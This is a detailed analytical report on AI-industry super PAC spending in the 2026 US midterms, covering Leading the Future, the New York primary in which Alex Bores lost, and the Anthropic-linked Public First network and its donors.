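The network concentrated on open seats and on districts that one party was almost certain to win in November. In those districts, the primary effectively decides the winner. Few people vote in primaries, and a few hundred thousand dollars can pay for much of the advertising. The table shows the network's main early races. The Texas figures come from The Texas Tribune and run through mid-March 2026, and the Illinois figures are Citation Needed's totals.

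| District | Candidate | Network's support | Primary result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas 10th | Chris Gober (R) | About $747,000 | Won |
| Texas 8th | Jessica Steinmann (R) | About $511,000 | Won |
| Texas 32nd | Jace Yarbrough (R) | Almost $130,000 | Won after his runoff opponent withdrew |
| Texas 19th | Tom Sell (R) | About $579,000, all for the runoff | Led with 40 per cent and went to a runoff |
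| North Carolina 1st | Laurie Buckhout (R) | A six-figure sum | Won |
| Illinois 8th | Melissa Bean (D) | $1.1 million | Won |
| Illinois 2nd | Jesse Jackson Jr. (D) | $1.4 million | Lost |

Fox News gives a lower total of $1.4 million for all four Texans. That matches the sum for Gober, Steinmann and Yarbrough, so it probably leaves out the money for Sell's runoff.

In Texas, American Mission ran an ad telling Republican voters that Gober was a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior". It mentioned investment in technology to "defeat China" but not AI. An ad for Steinmann said she would support the police, make life more affordable, and "promote and advance American innovation". The Public First network's super PACs also used generic names in Texas and ran ads that did not mention AI.

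Two weeks later the network was helping Democrats in Illinois. Brown (2026), in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*, found that ads and fliers from the two industries' groups mostly carried promises to fight the Trump administration and support liberal policies, and only occasionally alluded to AI or crypto. The same donors were paying to elect Trump's allies in one state and his opponents in another, and few voters in either state could have learned from the ads what the donors wanted.

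Craig Murphy, a Republican consultant in Texas, defended the approach to the Los Angeles Times, saying the network was "trying to be helpful in a campaign". Voters could also have checked the candidates' positions on AI (Steinmann's website, for example, has a section on it), but they had little reason to look if they did not know that AI investors were paying for the ads.

The results are weak evidence that the network's spending worked, because it often backed people who were already ahead. It spent nothing on Sell until he had won more than twice as many votes as any opponent. Gober's race is better evidence of its influence, since American Mission paid for nearly half of all the advertising for him. Jackson's defeat doesn't show much about the network's ads, because he had pleaded guilty in a fraud case in 2013 and Public First's Democratic super PAC spent about $1 million against him.

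The crypto super PAC Fairshake had less success in Illinois. It spent more than $10 million against Lieutenant Governor Juliana Stratton, who still won the Democratic nomination for Senate. It also helped defeat a progressive in the district where Jackson was running, but Donna Miller won that primary, and Think Big would presumably have preferred Jackson.

### Later races and what the support bought

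The network then pledged $1.5 million for three House candidates in Republican-held districts in Georgia, Montana and Iowa. Trump had already endorsed two of them. In May, the network announced $2 million for Senate candidates whom Trump supported in Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma, according to Fox News. American Mission eventually spent $1.2 million on the Louisiana candidate, Representative Julia Letlow.

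In California, Leading the Future supported Representative Jay Obernolte in his June 2 primary, calling him one of its "proven legislative champions". Two days after the primary, Obernolte and Lori Trahan released their draft preemption bill. The bill must have been nearly finished by the primary, so the timing does not show that the money influenced it. Obernolte was already working on the preemption the network wanted.

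Brian Roberts, a government professor at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Texas Tribune that the strategy was to "elect kindred spirits" rather than to change anyone's mind. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice thought that lawmakers who had seen the industry spend so much would at least listen to it and might be afraid to anger it. Both could be right, because the money can elect a supporter in Texas and also make a member from Oregon more careful.

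Leading the Future had supported the attempt to preempt state AI laws through the 2025 defence bill. Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, had called that attempt "outrageous". The network still endorsed her after she filled in a questionnaire from Build American AI, and Think Big spent $292,419 on ads for her. Hoyle first distanced herself from the endorsement, according to Transformer's *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future*. Shortly after Transformer asked the network for comment, she issued new statements calling for a "broad federal framework" and saying she could not ignore the industry.

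The group seems to have gained access to Hoyle more than it changed her views. She also asked for protection for workers and consumers, and a federal framework need not displace state laws. But her office revised its statement several times over the group, so it very likely valued the group's support.

Candidates the network supported did not always adopt its positions. It spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the Republican candidate for governor of Florida, who later supported state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who received about $1.1 million in support, called for federal guardrails to make AI development careful and transparent.

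### Its stated aims and the critics' objection

Hunt has described the network as supporting "policymakers who want a smart national regulatory framework for AI". Moffatt called for a "clear national framework" in May 2026, and in October Hunt asked for a "strong, responsible" one. The network also opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). It argues that federal action is needed because differing state rules would slow American companies in a race with China.

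Critics reply that a national standard would in practice mean no standard. NOTUS calls the phrase "national regulatory framework" a euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their AI laws. The network says the framework should be smart, clear, strong and responsible, but a framework could fit that description without requiring developers to do anything in particular. The network also supported the 2025 attempt to use the defence bill to ban enforcement of state AI laws, which strengthens the critics' case.

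Leading the Future's support for Obernolte is slight evidence against its critics' view, since his bills combined preemption with duties for large developers. However, a donor who cared only about preemption would also have supported him. Endorsing the FRONTIER Act's audits would answer the critics more convincingly.

Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a group formed to counter Leading the Future, told Reuters that the network's "sole purpose" was to oppose candidates who stand up for regulation. That is an exaggeration, since 78 per cent of the network's independent expenditures supported candidates. But some of those candidates were running against people who wanted stricter rules, so ads supporting them could have a similar effect to ads attacking their opponents.

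### Donors who pulled out

Brockman explained his political giving as part of OpenAI's mission, which he called "bigger than companies". He wanted to help the few politicians who supported AI despite its unpopularity. He and his wife also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. Some OpenAI employees thought the couple's donations went well beyond what the business needed.

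The objections grew in 2026. At a tense meeting in May, employees pressed Lehane to clarify OpenAI's relationship with Leading the Future. On June 1, the company published a post saying that it did not direct the network and that no outside political group spoke for it. Later that month, Bores lost his primary, and the internal protests intensified.

In September the New York Times reported that the Brockmans had abandoned their pledge to give another $25 million. Greg Brockman wrote to staff that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here", according to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*. He and his wife had no plans to give more "at this time". Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who leads the Congressional Progressive Caucus, credited progressives with making the network toxic. Brockman's message suggests that his employees' reaction mattered more,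 although they may have been responding to the same public criticism.

Conway followed in mid-October. A spokesperson said he would not donate again, and he started a separate effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and Democrats. His $500,000 was less than 1 per cent of the network's money, but he was its only named Democratic donor. His departure made the network's claim to be bipartisan less convincing, though it still supported candidates from both parties.

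The network still seems to have had enough money for the November elections after the two withdrawals. Bot Mutiny, citing The Intercept, reports that the network had $34 million in cash and had spent only $7.4 million on general election races by October 26. The Brockmans' missing $25 million will matter more if the network wants to spend heavily in 2028.

Innovation Council Action, a pro-AI group aligned with Trump, is on the same side as Leading the Future. According to a Fox News headline from the spring of 2026, a new group backed by Trump's allies, presumably this one, planned to spend $100 million on the midterms. That would be more than Leading the Future's federal super PACs received from their donors, but the sum may be mostly pledges, as Leading the Future's announced sum was.

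## The New York primary: the campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary for Congress on June 23, 2026, by four points to Micah Lasher, a fellow state legislator who had co-sponsored the act. Think Big, the Democratic arm of Leading the Future, had spent $8.16 million against Bores, while groups that want stricter AI rules had spent about $21 million supporting him.

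Bores's defeat is the best-known case of AI industry money being used to punish a politician. It is weaker evidence of the spending's influence than it seems, because Bores was a long shot before the first ad ran and most of the local Democratic establishment backed Lasher.

### Why the network chose Bores

New York's 12th district covers the middle of Manhattan and has the highest income per head in the country (WYSU, 2026). Its representative, Jerry Nadler, was retiring after more than three decades in Congress. Democrats outnumber Republicans there by more than six to one, according to *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat* (Campbell and Wuthmann, 2026), so the primary in effect chose Nadler's successor.

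Leading the Future made Bores its first target in November 2025, while the RAISE Act was still waiting for Governor Hochul's signature.

The network says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). That is an odd reason to oppose Bores, who was trying to leave Albany and regulate AI from Congress. The network may have expected, reasonably, that he would vote against preempting his own law.

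The network probably also disliked the federal rules he wanted. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* lists among his proposals mandatory reporting and independent safety testing for frontier models, and emergency plans that might include a kill switch. In April 2026 he added a tax on AI use and on equity in frontier developers, to compensate people who lose their jobs. The tax gave the network's donors another reason to keep paying, though it cannot explain why the network had targeted him five months earlier.

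Bores thought his technical background made him a target. He has a master's degree in computer science and said he "can't be dismissed" as someone who does not understand the technology, according to News Ghana's *Big Tech Pours US$125 Million Into Race Against AI Watchdog Candidate*. His background may be part of the reason, though this explanation is also flattering to him as a candidate.

He was also a convenient target, because a group that attacks a candidate who will probably lose anyway takes little risk and can claim credit afterwards. When the network entered the race, bettors on the prediction market Kalshi put his chance of winning at 10 per cent and Lasher's at 61 per cent.

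### What the ads said

The campaign against Bores began with an ad arguing that AI laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", WYSU reported. By January, Think Big was attacking him over his former job at Palantir, which works for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Think Big spent $326,000 on the Palantir ad, after nearly $120,000 on the initial attack, according to City & State (2026).

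The attack ads accused Bores of having built and sold the technology behind deportations. Bores worked for Palantir, but he says he quit in 2019 because of its contract work for ICE. His campaign sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter calling the claims false, but Think Big continued its attacks. Later ads criticised him for taking donations from Palantir employees and for getting help from rival super PACs. City & State (2026) found that current and former Palantir employees accounted for 5 per cent of the donations he received from inside the district.

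News Ghana points out the irony that Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale helps fund the network behind these ads, although his listed donation went to the network's Republican arm.

The change of subject made sense in a district full of Democrats who oppose President Trump. Few of them were likely to turn against a candidate for slowing innovation, but many might for helping ICE. The change also makes the result weak evidence of what voters thought of AI safety laws, since anyone who rejected Bores over deportations was not expressing an opinion on requirements such as incident reports.

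### How Bores used the attacks

Bores made the super PAC's opposition central to his campaign. "They're targeting me to make an example of me," he said, warning that the spending would deter other legislators from regulating AI. His spokesperson, Alyssa Cass, told donors and reporters that "the worst people in America" were spending $10 million against him. Think Big eventually spent less than that. The attacks gave Bores a reason to ask for money far outside Manhattan. Lasher's campaign raised a larger share of its donations from the district, the city and the state than any of the three rival campaigns that City & State examined.

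Some of Bores's donors worked for the companies he wanted to regulate. By June 4, Transformer had counted 56 contributions from Anthropic employees, worth $186,000; 30 from Google employees, worth $73,800; and 21 from OpenAI employees, worth $57,500. OpenAI's president, by contrast, was a main funder of the campaign against Bores. By the end of the race, AI company employees had donated more than $450,000.

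The attacks also brought him national press coverage, which a state legislator in an eight-way race would normally struggle to get, and much of it was favourable.

### How the money for him arrived

The first large sum came in February 2026, when the Democratic arm of Public First Action put $450,000 into the race. Think Big had already spent $1.1 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). The table shows how the balance changed, in millions of dollars.

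| Date | AI groups against Bores | AI groups for Bores |
|---|---|---|
| February 19 | 1.1 | 0.45 |
| Early March | 1.95 | 0.60 |
| June 4 | 4.17 | 5.50 |
| About June 10 | 6.46 | At least 7.5 |
| Final | 8.16 | 20.8 |

Bores's opponents outspent his allies by more than three to one until March. His allies had caught up by June and finished ahead by about five to two.

Most of the money for Bores came very late. In a June 10 filing with the FEC (2026), Jobs and Democracy, the Public First network's super PAC for Democratic races, reported having spent $3.9 million on him. Its final total was $15.03 million, so it spent about $11 million in the last two weeks, partly after early voting had begun. Think Big also sped up, spending about half its total after June 4.

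The next table lists all the outside spending. The totals for Think Big and Jobs and Democracy come from Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) and its companion page on Jobs and Democracy, which use FEC data as of December 1. The other amounts come from news reports around the primary.

| Spender | Purpose | Amount | Main backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Against Bores | $8.16 million | Leading the Future |
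| Jobs and Democracy | For Bores | $15.03 million | Public First network |
| You Can Push Back | For Bores | $3.3 million | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor |
| DREAM NYC | For Bores | $2.5 million | AI workers and people linked to AI safety |
| Michael Bloomberg's super PAC | For Lasher | About $10 million | Michael Bloomberg |
| Nuestro PAC | Against Lasher | Nearly $2 million | Undisclosed before the vote |

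These sums total about $41 million, slightly more than the $39 million that Campbell and Wuthmann reported on election night. If attacks on Lasher count as help for Bores, and vice versa, Bores had about $23 million of outside help and Lasher about $18 million.

Estimates of Jobs and Democracy's spending range from $13 million to $15 million. Transformer gave the lower figure just after the primary, probably before the last reports were filed. Its tracker and NDTV Profit both give about $15 million. That figure could be slightly too high, because Citation Needed (2026) lists three purchases of exactly $294,142 on June 15. Some filings may repeat the same purchase, or the committee may have bought ads in equal instalments.

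Headlines that called the race a proxy war between Anthropic and OpenAI simplified both sides. The money against Bores came from OpenAI's president, not the company. Anthropic had barred Public First Action from using its gift in federal elections, though the gift could still have freed up other donors' money for the race.

### DREAM NYC and late disclosure

DREAM NYC, which registered with a Washington address, spent only on Bores. According to Transformer, its largest early donors were Daniel Ziegler, an Anthropic employee who gave $290,000, and Dylan Mavrides of the trading firm Jane Street, who gave $100,000. Some of the group's backers have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about dangerous AI.

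According to its report to the FEC (2026), the committee had about $104,000 in cash on June 3 and had spent $1.1 million so far that year. To reach $2.5 million in spending, it must have raised or borrowed well over $1 million in the final three weeks. Voters could not have found the sources of that money in the committee's last report before the primary.

The same was true of Nuestro PAC, a group that mobilises Latino voters. Hell Gate's *Morning Spew* (2026) noted a week before the vote that nobody would know who had paid for the PAC's attacks on Lasher until the election was over, so late money was a problem on Bores's side too.

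The same person signed the June filings of DREAM NYC and Jobs and Democracy. The law allows super PACs to plan their spending together, so the shared signature is not evidence of illegal coordination with Bores's campaign.

### The result

Lasher beat Bores by 39 per cent to 35 per cent, with 98 per cent of ballot scanners reporting, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026). Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came third with 11 per cent. The health researcher Nina Schwalbe won 7 per cent, and George Conway, a lawyer and former Republican known for attacking Trump, won 6 per cent.

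In his victory speech, Lasher told the "two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the seat, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." He had made his own promises on AI, supporting a national moratorium on building data centres, limits on the government's use of AI for mass surveillance, and wage insurance for workers.

A moratorium on data centres would probably hurt frontier developers more than the reporting duties in the RAISE Act would. Rogelberg (2026) wrote in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that Lasher had promised to pursue the same regulatory agenda as Bores, whom he beat. That overstates the similarity, because Bores's plans for frontier models were much more detailed. Still, after Leading the Future spent $8 million, the congressional nomination went to Lasher, who had sponsored the law the group was fighting.

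The network did not celebrate much. Its co-leader, Josh Vlasto, issued a general statement supporting a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails". Bores blamed "a handful of oligarchs" who he said wanted no regulation of their industry.

### Whether the money beat him

Bores's betting odds rose after the network entered the race, which suggests that the attack ads were not destroying his candidacy. His chance of winning on Kalshi had tripled to 31 per cent by the day before the election. Part of that gain came from bettors giving up on the rest of the field, whose combined odds fell from 29 per cent to 1 per cent, while Lasher's rose from 61 to 68 per cent. But Bores also gained on Lasher, whose odds went from six times his to about twice his.

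Polls give a rougher picture, especially early on. In March each side released a poll that suited it, as Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reported:

| Poll commissioned by | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First Action | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% |
| Leading the Future | 11% | 6% | 23% | 13% |
| George Conway's campaign | 11% | – | 25% | – |

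Brad Carson of Public First said that Leading the Future had spent nearly $2 million smearing Bores and "the result is that he's leading the primary". He was not leading in two of the three polls. Leading the Future's poll looks no more reliable, since it had the eventual winner at 6 per cent. With so many undecided voters and so many pollsters with a stake in the race, the polls cannot show whether the ads were working.

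An independent poll in April had Bores losing by nine points. Polls in May had the gap at four points or less, and some put him ahead. He seems to have closed most of the gap before most of the money for him arrived, and the extra $15 million his allies spent after June 4 did not visibly improve his position. Late spending by Think Big and Bloomberg may have offset its effect, or voters may have seen as many ads as they could take in. A difference of a few points is also well within the normal error of a primary poll.

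The attacks could still have lost Bores the seat. His defeat was narrow, and Think Big faced little competing advertising in the first months. Without the attacks, he might have lost fewer voters over Palantir, but he would also have had less press coverage, fewer donations and probably much less help from Public First. The industry beat him only if the attacks lost him more votes than the extra coverage, donations and help gained him, and the public evidence is not enough to tell whether they did.

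Lasher also had advantages unrelated to AI. He had worked for Nadler, Hochul and Bloomberg, and all three supported him. So did City Comptroller Mark Levine and many of the district's influential Democratic clubs, according to *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center* (Nichols, 2026). Newser's *Bloomberg Plans to Dump Major Money in Key NYC House Race* (2026) reported in March that Bloomberg planned to spend about $5 million on the race. He ended up spending twice that. If advertising decided the primary, Bloomberg deserves more credit for the result than Think Big, because he spent more and specifically wanted Lasher to win.

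Mayor Zohran Mamdani endorsed nobody in the 12th District, though he might have been a counterweight. Candidates he endorsed won at least two other House primaries in the city that night.

### Three explanations and their weak points

Local backing is the simplest explanation for Lasher's win. He had the support of the governor, the retiring member and the party clubs, and he was the favourite before any AI group spent money. But local backing doesn't explain as well why the race was so close in May, or why he needed $10 million from a billionaire. Bores started with a 10 per cent chance of winning and finished four points behind, so something other than endorsements was moving voters.

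Some people think Leading the Future caused Bores's rise by making him famous, citing his rising odds, the national coverage and the $21 million from his allies. But Bores still lost, and much of his fame came from the Palantir story. Schlossberg, the best-known candidate in the race, finished with 11 per cent. Bores might also have risen without the network, as voters deserted the weaker candidates and looked for an alternative to Lasher.

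The industry's defenders and critics often agree that the campaign was meant to warn other politicians. Adam Kovacevich runs Chamber of Progress, one of the trade groups that wanted the RAISE Act vetoed. He told Rogelberg that super PAC strategies are partly about "sending a signal to other politicians". He said Leading the Future's signal was that politicians who push for AI regulation without the industry's input will become targets.

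If the network meant its spending as a warning to other politicians, that would explain why it attacked the RAISE Act's lead sponsor and left a co-sponsor alone. That choice makes little sense as an attempt to change how the district's representative votes in Congress. But the warning was muddled. Bores became a target even though he had asked the leading AI companies for comments on early drafts of the act. Other politicians also saw $21 million go toward defending him, which Kovacevich interprets as a signal from Public First that it will support politicians who lead on AI regulation.

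Despite the warning, Illinois was the next state to act, and Governor Pritzker signed its stricter law two weeks after the primary. Illinois politicians may have felt safe because the legislature had already passed the bill, and a governor is harder to frighten than a state legislator seeking higher office. Such a legislator might also doubt that anyone would spend $21 million on a less famous race. Kovacevich thinks another battle like the New York primary is unlikely.

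The primary was a poor test of how much voters care about AI. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, and AI ranked 29th in importance, although it had risen faster than any other issue. Both leading candidates had sponsored the RAISE Act, so voters in the 12th district could not have used the election to reject it.

In November, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, advised "any group, staff member, or failed candidate" serious about AI regulation to build a broad coalition. He did not name Bores but appeared to be alluding to his loss, since Bores was the only well-known candidate the network had spent heavily to defeat.

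## Public First and other groups that want stricter rules

The Public First network, which spent $15 million supporting Bores, was formed to counter Leading the Future. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, founded its nonprofit, Public First Action, in November 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Anthropic, by far the nonprofit's largest known donor, has given it $40 million but does not allow it to use that money in elections. The money for campaign ads has therefore come from Anthropic employees, a few other named people, and donors whose names are not public.

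### What the network asks for

When it announced its first gift in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed four policies that Public First Action would promote:

- rules that make frontier developers show how they manage risks
- a federal framework for AI, with no preemption of state laws "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards"
- export controls on AI chips
- targeted rules on AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks

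The group also campaigns for whistleblower protections, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026).

Public First could therefore accept preemption under certain conditions. Leading the Future also wants a national framework, so the two networks disagree mainly about what it should require of developers. A bill like the FRONTIER Act, which combines preemption with audits, might have met the February condition.

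The network's demands seem to have grown after the November elections. In a memo that month, it set a goal of federal AI laws that leave states free to make their own rules, according to a Russian-language news story, *Anthropic готовит политическую кампанию против Big Tech перед выборами в США* (2026). That is close to the floor preemption that Representative Trahan proposed the same month. According to the memo, the network also plans to make AI a leading issue in the 2028 races for president, Congress, governor, state legislature and attorney general. The attorney general races matter because attorneys general enforce the frontier laws in California and New York.

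### How the money reaches the super PACs

According to *Public First*, from the campaign-finance tracker Citation Needed, Carson leads Jobs and Democracy, the super PAC for Democratic races, and Stewart leads Defending Our Values, the one for Republican races. A third super PAC, also called Public First, collects money and passes it to the other two.

Donors can give to the Public First super PAC, which discloses their names, or to the nonprofit, which lets them stay anonymous. The super PAC raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter of 2026 and sent $3.3 million of it to Jobs and Democracy. The nonprofit sent Jobs and Democracy about three times as much that quarter, nearly $10 million according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

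The three super PACs together held about $2 million at the end of June, while Leading the Future held $31.5 million. The $2 million understates the network's funds, because the network keeps most of its money in the nonprofit until a super PAC needs it.

The nonprofit does not report its fundraising to the FEC, so most of the figures in the next table are the group's own claims.

| Date in 2026 | Amount | What it measures |
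|---|---|---|
| February | Nearly $50 million | Raised so far, according to Carson |
| Mid-April | More than $50 million | Cash on hand, according to Carson |
| June 30 | More than $80 million | Raised so far |
| July 21 | More than $100 million | The June total plus Anthropic's second gift |
| November | More than $63 million | Spent on the midterms |

The February figure is the least clear. Carson's spokesperson would not say whether it covered the nonprofit, the super PACs or both, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*.

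A quarter of the June total came in during the last ten days of the month, a period that included Bores's defeat. The organisers attributed the surge to a backlash against the industry's super PACs. None of it came from Anthropic, a person familiar with the matter said in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. Losing the New York primary therefore seems to have been good for fundraising. (The pre-election report by Scripps News that half of the group's $80 million came from Anthropic probably counts the July gift in the company's share but leaves it out of the total.)

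The group claims to have spent $63 million, much more than the $23.3 million in federal independent expenditures that Citation Needed had counted by October 22. Some of the difference must be spending in the final two weeks. The rest is probably issue ads, state races and running costs.

### The named donors

| Donor | Employer | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic (chief executive) | $1,000,000 |
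| Peter Lofgren | Anthropic | $999,900 |
| Shauna Kravec | Anthropic | $500,000 |
| Michael Cohen | University of California, Berkeley | $500,000 |
| Jan Leike | Anthropic | $400,000 |
| Nicholas Joseph | Anthropic | $250,000 |
| A Google DeepMind employee | Google | $250,000 |

Amodei donated in May, and Citation Needed reports that the other four Anthropic employees donated between June 8 and 11, less than three weeks before the New York primary. The Public First super PAC passed almost everything it raised that quarter to its Democratic arm, which was spending heavily on Bores. Carson's network could use Amodei's $1 million to help Bores, but not Anthropic's $20 million.

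The contractor ban does not cover Amodei's gift or Greg Brockman's gifts to Leading the Future. A voter might reasonably see little difference between a company's money and money from the person who runs it. Voters in the New York primary could not have weighed Amodei's gift, because the filing that disclosed it did not come out until mid-July.

Unlike their president, the OpenAI employees who gave the most sent hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups supporting him (Pho and Waldron, 2026, *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*).

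### Anthropic's two gifts and the restriction on them

Anthropic announced its first $20 million on February 12, 2026, without mentioning any restriction. Reporters assumed the money would pay for election ads. Birnbaum wrote in Bloomberg's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* that the gift would strengthen the fight against Leading the Future.

In April, Transformer asked Anthropic whether its donation to Public First Action complied with the ban on political contributions by federal contractors. A spokesperson said the company had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections". Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had mentioned this restriction in the two months since the announcement, even though many news stories had got it wrong.

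A contractor may give to a nonprofit like Public First Action. But if Anthropic had not restricted how its money could be used and the group had passed some of it on to its super PACs, the company could have faced a complaint that it had made an illegal contribution indirectly.

Transformer argued that the silence helped the network because the apparent prospect of millions more from Anthropic made Public First look like a serious match for Leading the Future. That impression could attract other donors and reassure politicians who wanted to support regulation. Transformer concluded that the group might be a "paper tiger", but this turned out to be wrong. Within ten weeks, the network had put $15 million into one primary without using Anthropic's gift.

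Anthropic (2026) announced the second $20 million on July 21 and said that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate for "federal, state, or local office". This restriction is broader than the April statement, which mentioned only federal elections, and the contractor ban, which does not cover state or local elections.

Anthropic also gave $900,000 to Democratic Party committees and voter-turnout efforts in California days before the November election, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Anthropic’s $900,000 California Democrats donation explained* (2026), which summarises a New York Post story. The state party received $525,000, a turnout group $150,000 and five county organisations $45,000 each. The party said the contributions would help it "elect Democrats up and down the ballot". These payments don't break the restriction on Anthropic's gifts to Public First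 Action, but they and the company's PAC, AnthroPAC, make it harder to describe Anthropic as a company that pays for public education and stays out of elections.

### What the restricted money can buy

Public First Action can still spend Anthropic's money on staff, polling, policy work and issue ads. One of its ad campaigns told viewers that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked them to call and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards". According to Transformer, tax rules do not necessarily treat such an ad as political activity, though Gottheimer presumably welcomed it as much as he would have welcomed an ad asking for votes.

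If Anthropic's gifts pay for Public First Action's salaries and research, the group can send more of its other donors' money to its super PACs.

The tax rules make this effect stronger. Lawyers usually take the limit on a 501(c)(4)'s election work to mean less than half of its spending. If other donors give $40 million, the group can spend just under $20 million of it on elections. If Anthropic adds $40 million and the group spends all of that on education, total spending rises to $80 million, and the group can spend nearly all of the other donors' $40 million on elections. Anthropic's money would roughly double the group's election spending limit, even though none of it would be spent on elections.

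No public evidence shows that Public First Action has come close to this limit. Transformer suggested that the group might have to stay well below half to be safe. Still, the restriction reduces Anthropic's legal exposure much more than it reduces the gifts' effect on elections.

### Anthropic's reasons and the charge of self-interest

Anthropic said in February that "vast resources" had gone to political organisations that opposed AI safeguards, while few groups were organising support for the safeguards. It cited a poll in which 69 per cent of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. It also denied that the policies it supported were self-serving, saying they would mean more scrutiny of companies like Anthropic.

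By July the company was arguing that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that governments should be able to check developers' safety claims, fine developers, and slow or block the release of a model that poses a serious risk of catastrophe.

Critics say Anthropic wants regulation to hold back its competitors, and they call Amodei a hypocrite for warning about dangerous models while building better ones. Amodei and the company reply that their concern is genuine, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised by PYMNTS. Futurism describes Public First Action as a vehicle for one company's agenda, "backed solely by Anthropic". The claim about its funding is wrong, because other donors gave about three-quarters of the money the group had raised by the end of June.

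The charge of self-interest fits some of the policies better than others. Anthropic would benefit directly from export controls, which would slow its Chinese competitors, and from the action it wants against distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the output of another company's model. Transparency rules would also bind its large rivals without much burden on Anthropic, but they would do little to hold back start-ups, because Anthropic wants them to cover only the developers of the most powerful models.

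The company's request for a government power to block releases is harder to explain as self-interest. It made the request in July 2026, a month after export controls had shown how such a power could harm it. It may have hoped that a law with clear criteria would be easier to live with than sudden decisions by officials.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) objects more broadly that a few companies and investors drown out everyone else, whatever they ask for. It groups Anthropic with Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz in a small set of donors who together gave over $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits before the midterms. Even a voter who agrees with Anthropic about audits has no say in which parts of AI policy its money promotes. For example, the network's priorities do not include job losses from AI or the local effects of data centres, although many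 voters worry about both.

### The primaries outside New York

The next table shows the network's largest independent expenditures outside New York through October 22, 2026, as counted by Citation Needed.

| Candidate | Race | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Valerie Foushee (D) | North Carolina 4th | $1.6 million in support |
| Carlos De La Cruz (R) | Texas 35th | $1.5 million in support |
| Celeste Maloy (R) | Utah 3rd | $999,000 in support |
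| Rhett Marques (R) | Alabama 2nd | $960,000 in support |
| Scott Singer (R) | Florida 25th | $857,000 in support |
| Kevin Hern (R) | Oklahoma, Senate | $808,000 in support |
| Daniel Franzese (R) | Florida 25th | $740,000 in opposition |

By this count, more than half of the network's spending supported Bores. Excluding that money, the network spent about $6.5 million supporting Republicans and $2.4 million supporting Democrats. News coverage of the New York primary could easily have made it seem that the network mainly helps Democrats.

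Foushee, a sitting member of Congress, narrowly beat Nida Allam, a progressive challenger, in the North Carolina primary. The $1.6 million could well have made the difference in such a close race, which is harder to argue about candidates who won easily. Foushee had also worked on AI as a co-chair of the House Democrats' commission on it. After the November election she promised to regulate chatbots and demand federal transparency and technical standards, according to NDTV Profit.

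Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, one of the legislators behind Colorado's AI Act, both won House seats in November with the network's help. Neither was among the eight candidates on whom it had spent the most by October 22, so it had probably spent less than $740,000 on each, less than half of what it had spent on De La Cruz. They did more to write state AI laws than almost anyone else the network supported, but it may have spent less on them because they needed less help.

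By July the network had supported candidates in 11 races, and all the candidates except Bores had won, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's office website. Carson then planned to spend in 50 to 60 races by November, but the network supported only 17 candidates for Congress. The cost of the New York primary may be one reason for the lower number, since $15 million would have paid for nine more campaigns the size of Foushee's.

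### Objections from its own side

Some of the sharpest criticism of Public First comes from people who share its aims. Transformer found it ironic that a group with "Accountability and Transparency" first on its list of AI issues was hiding its own donors. The nonprofit had moved $5.5 million into its super PACs by April, and the total reached about $15 million over the next three months. Public First Action declined to discuss its donors.

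Leading the Future was the more open of the two networks on this point, at least until The Intercept reported on its use of Delaware companies.

Michael Cohen, the Berkeley researcher, told Transformer that using a nonprofit this way "seems pretty standard". He had given to the super PAC under his own name to counteract the AI industry's spending. The practice is standard in Washington, but voters cannot tell whether an anonymous donor is a worried researcher or an investor with shares in Anthropic.

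A reader commenting on the same article accused the network of funding "MAGA conservatives with no real commitments to AI Safety" against more moderate Republicans, and of alienating the left by spending in divisive primaries. The second complaint fits the Foushee race. A progressive like Allam would not obviously have been easier on AI companies, and her supporters had reason to resent a group with ties to an AI company.

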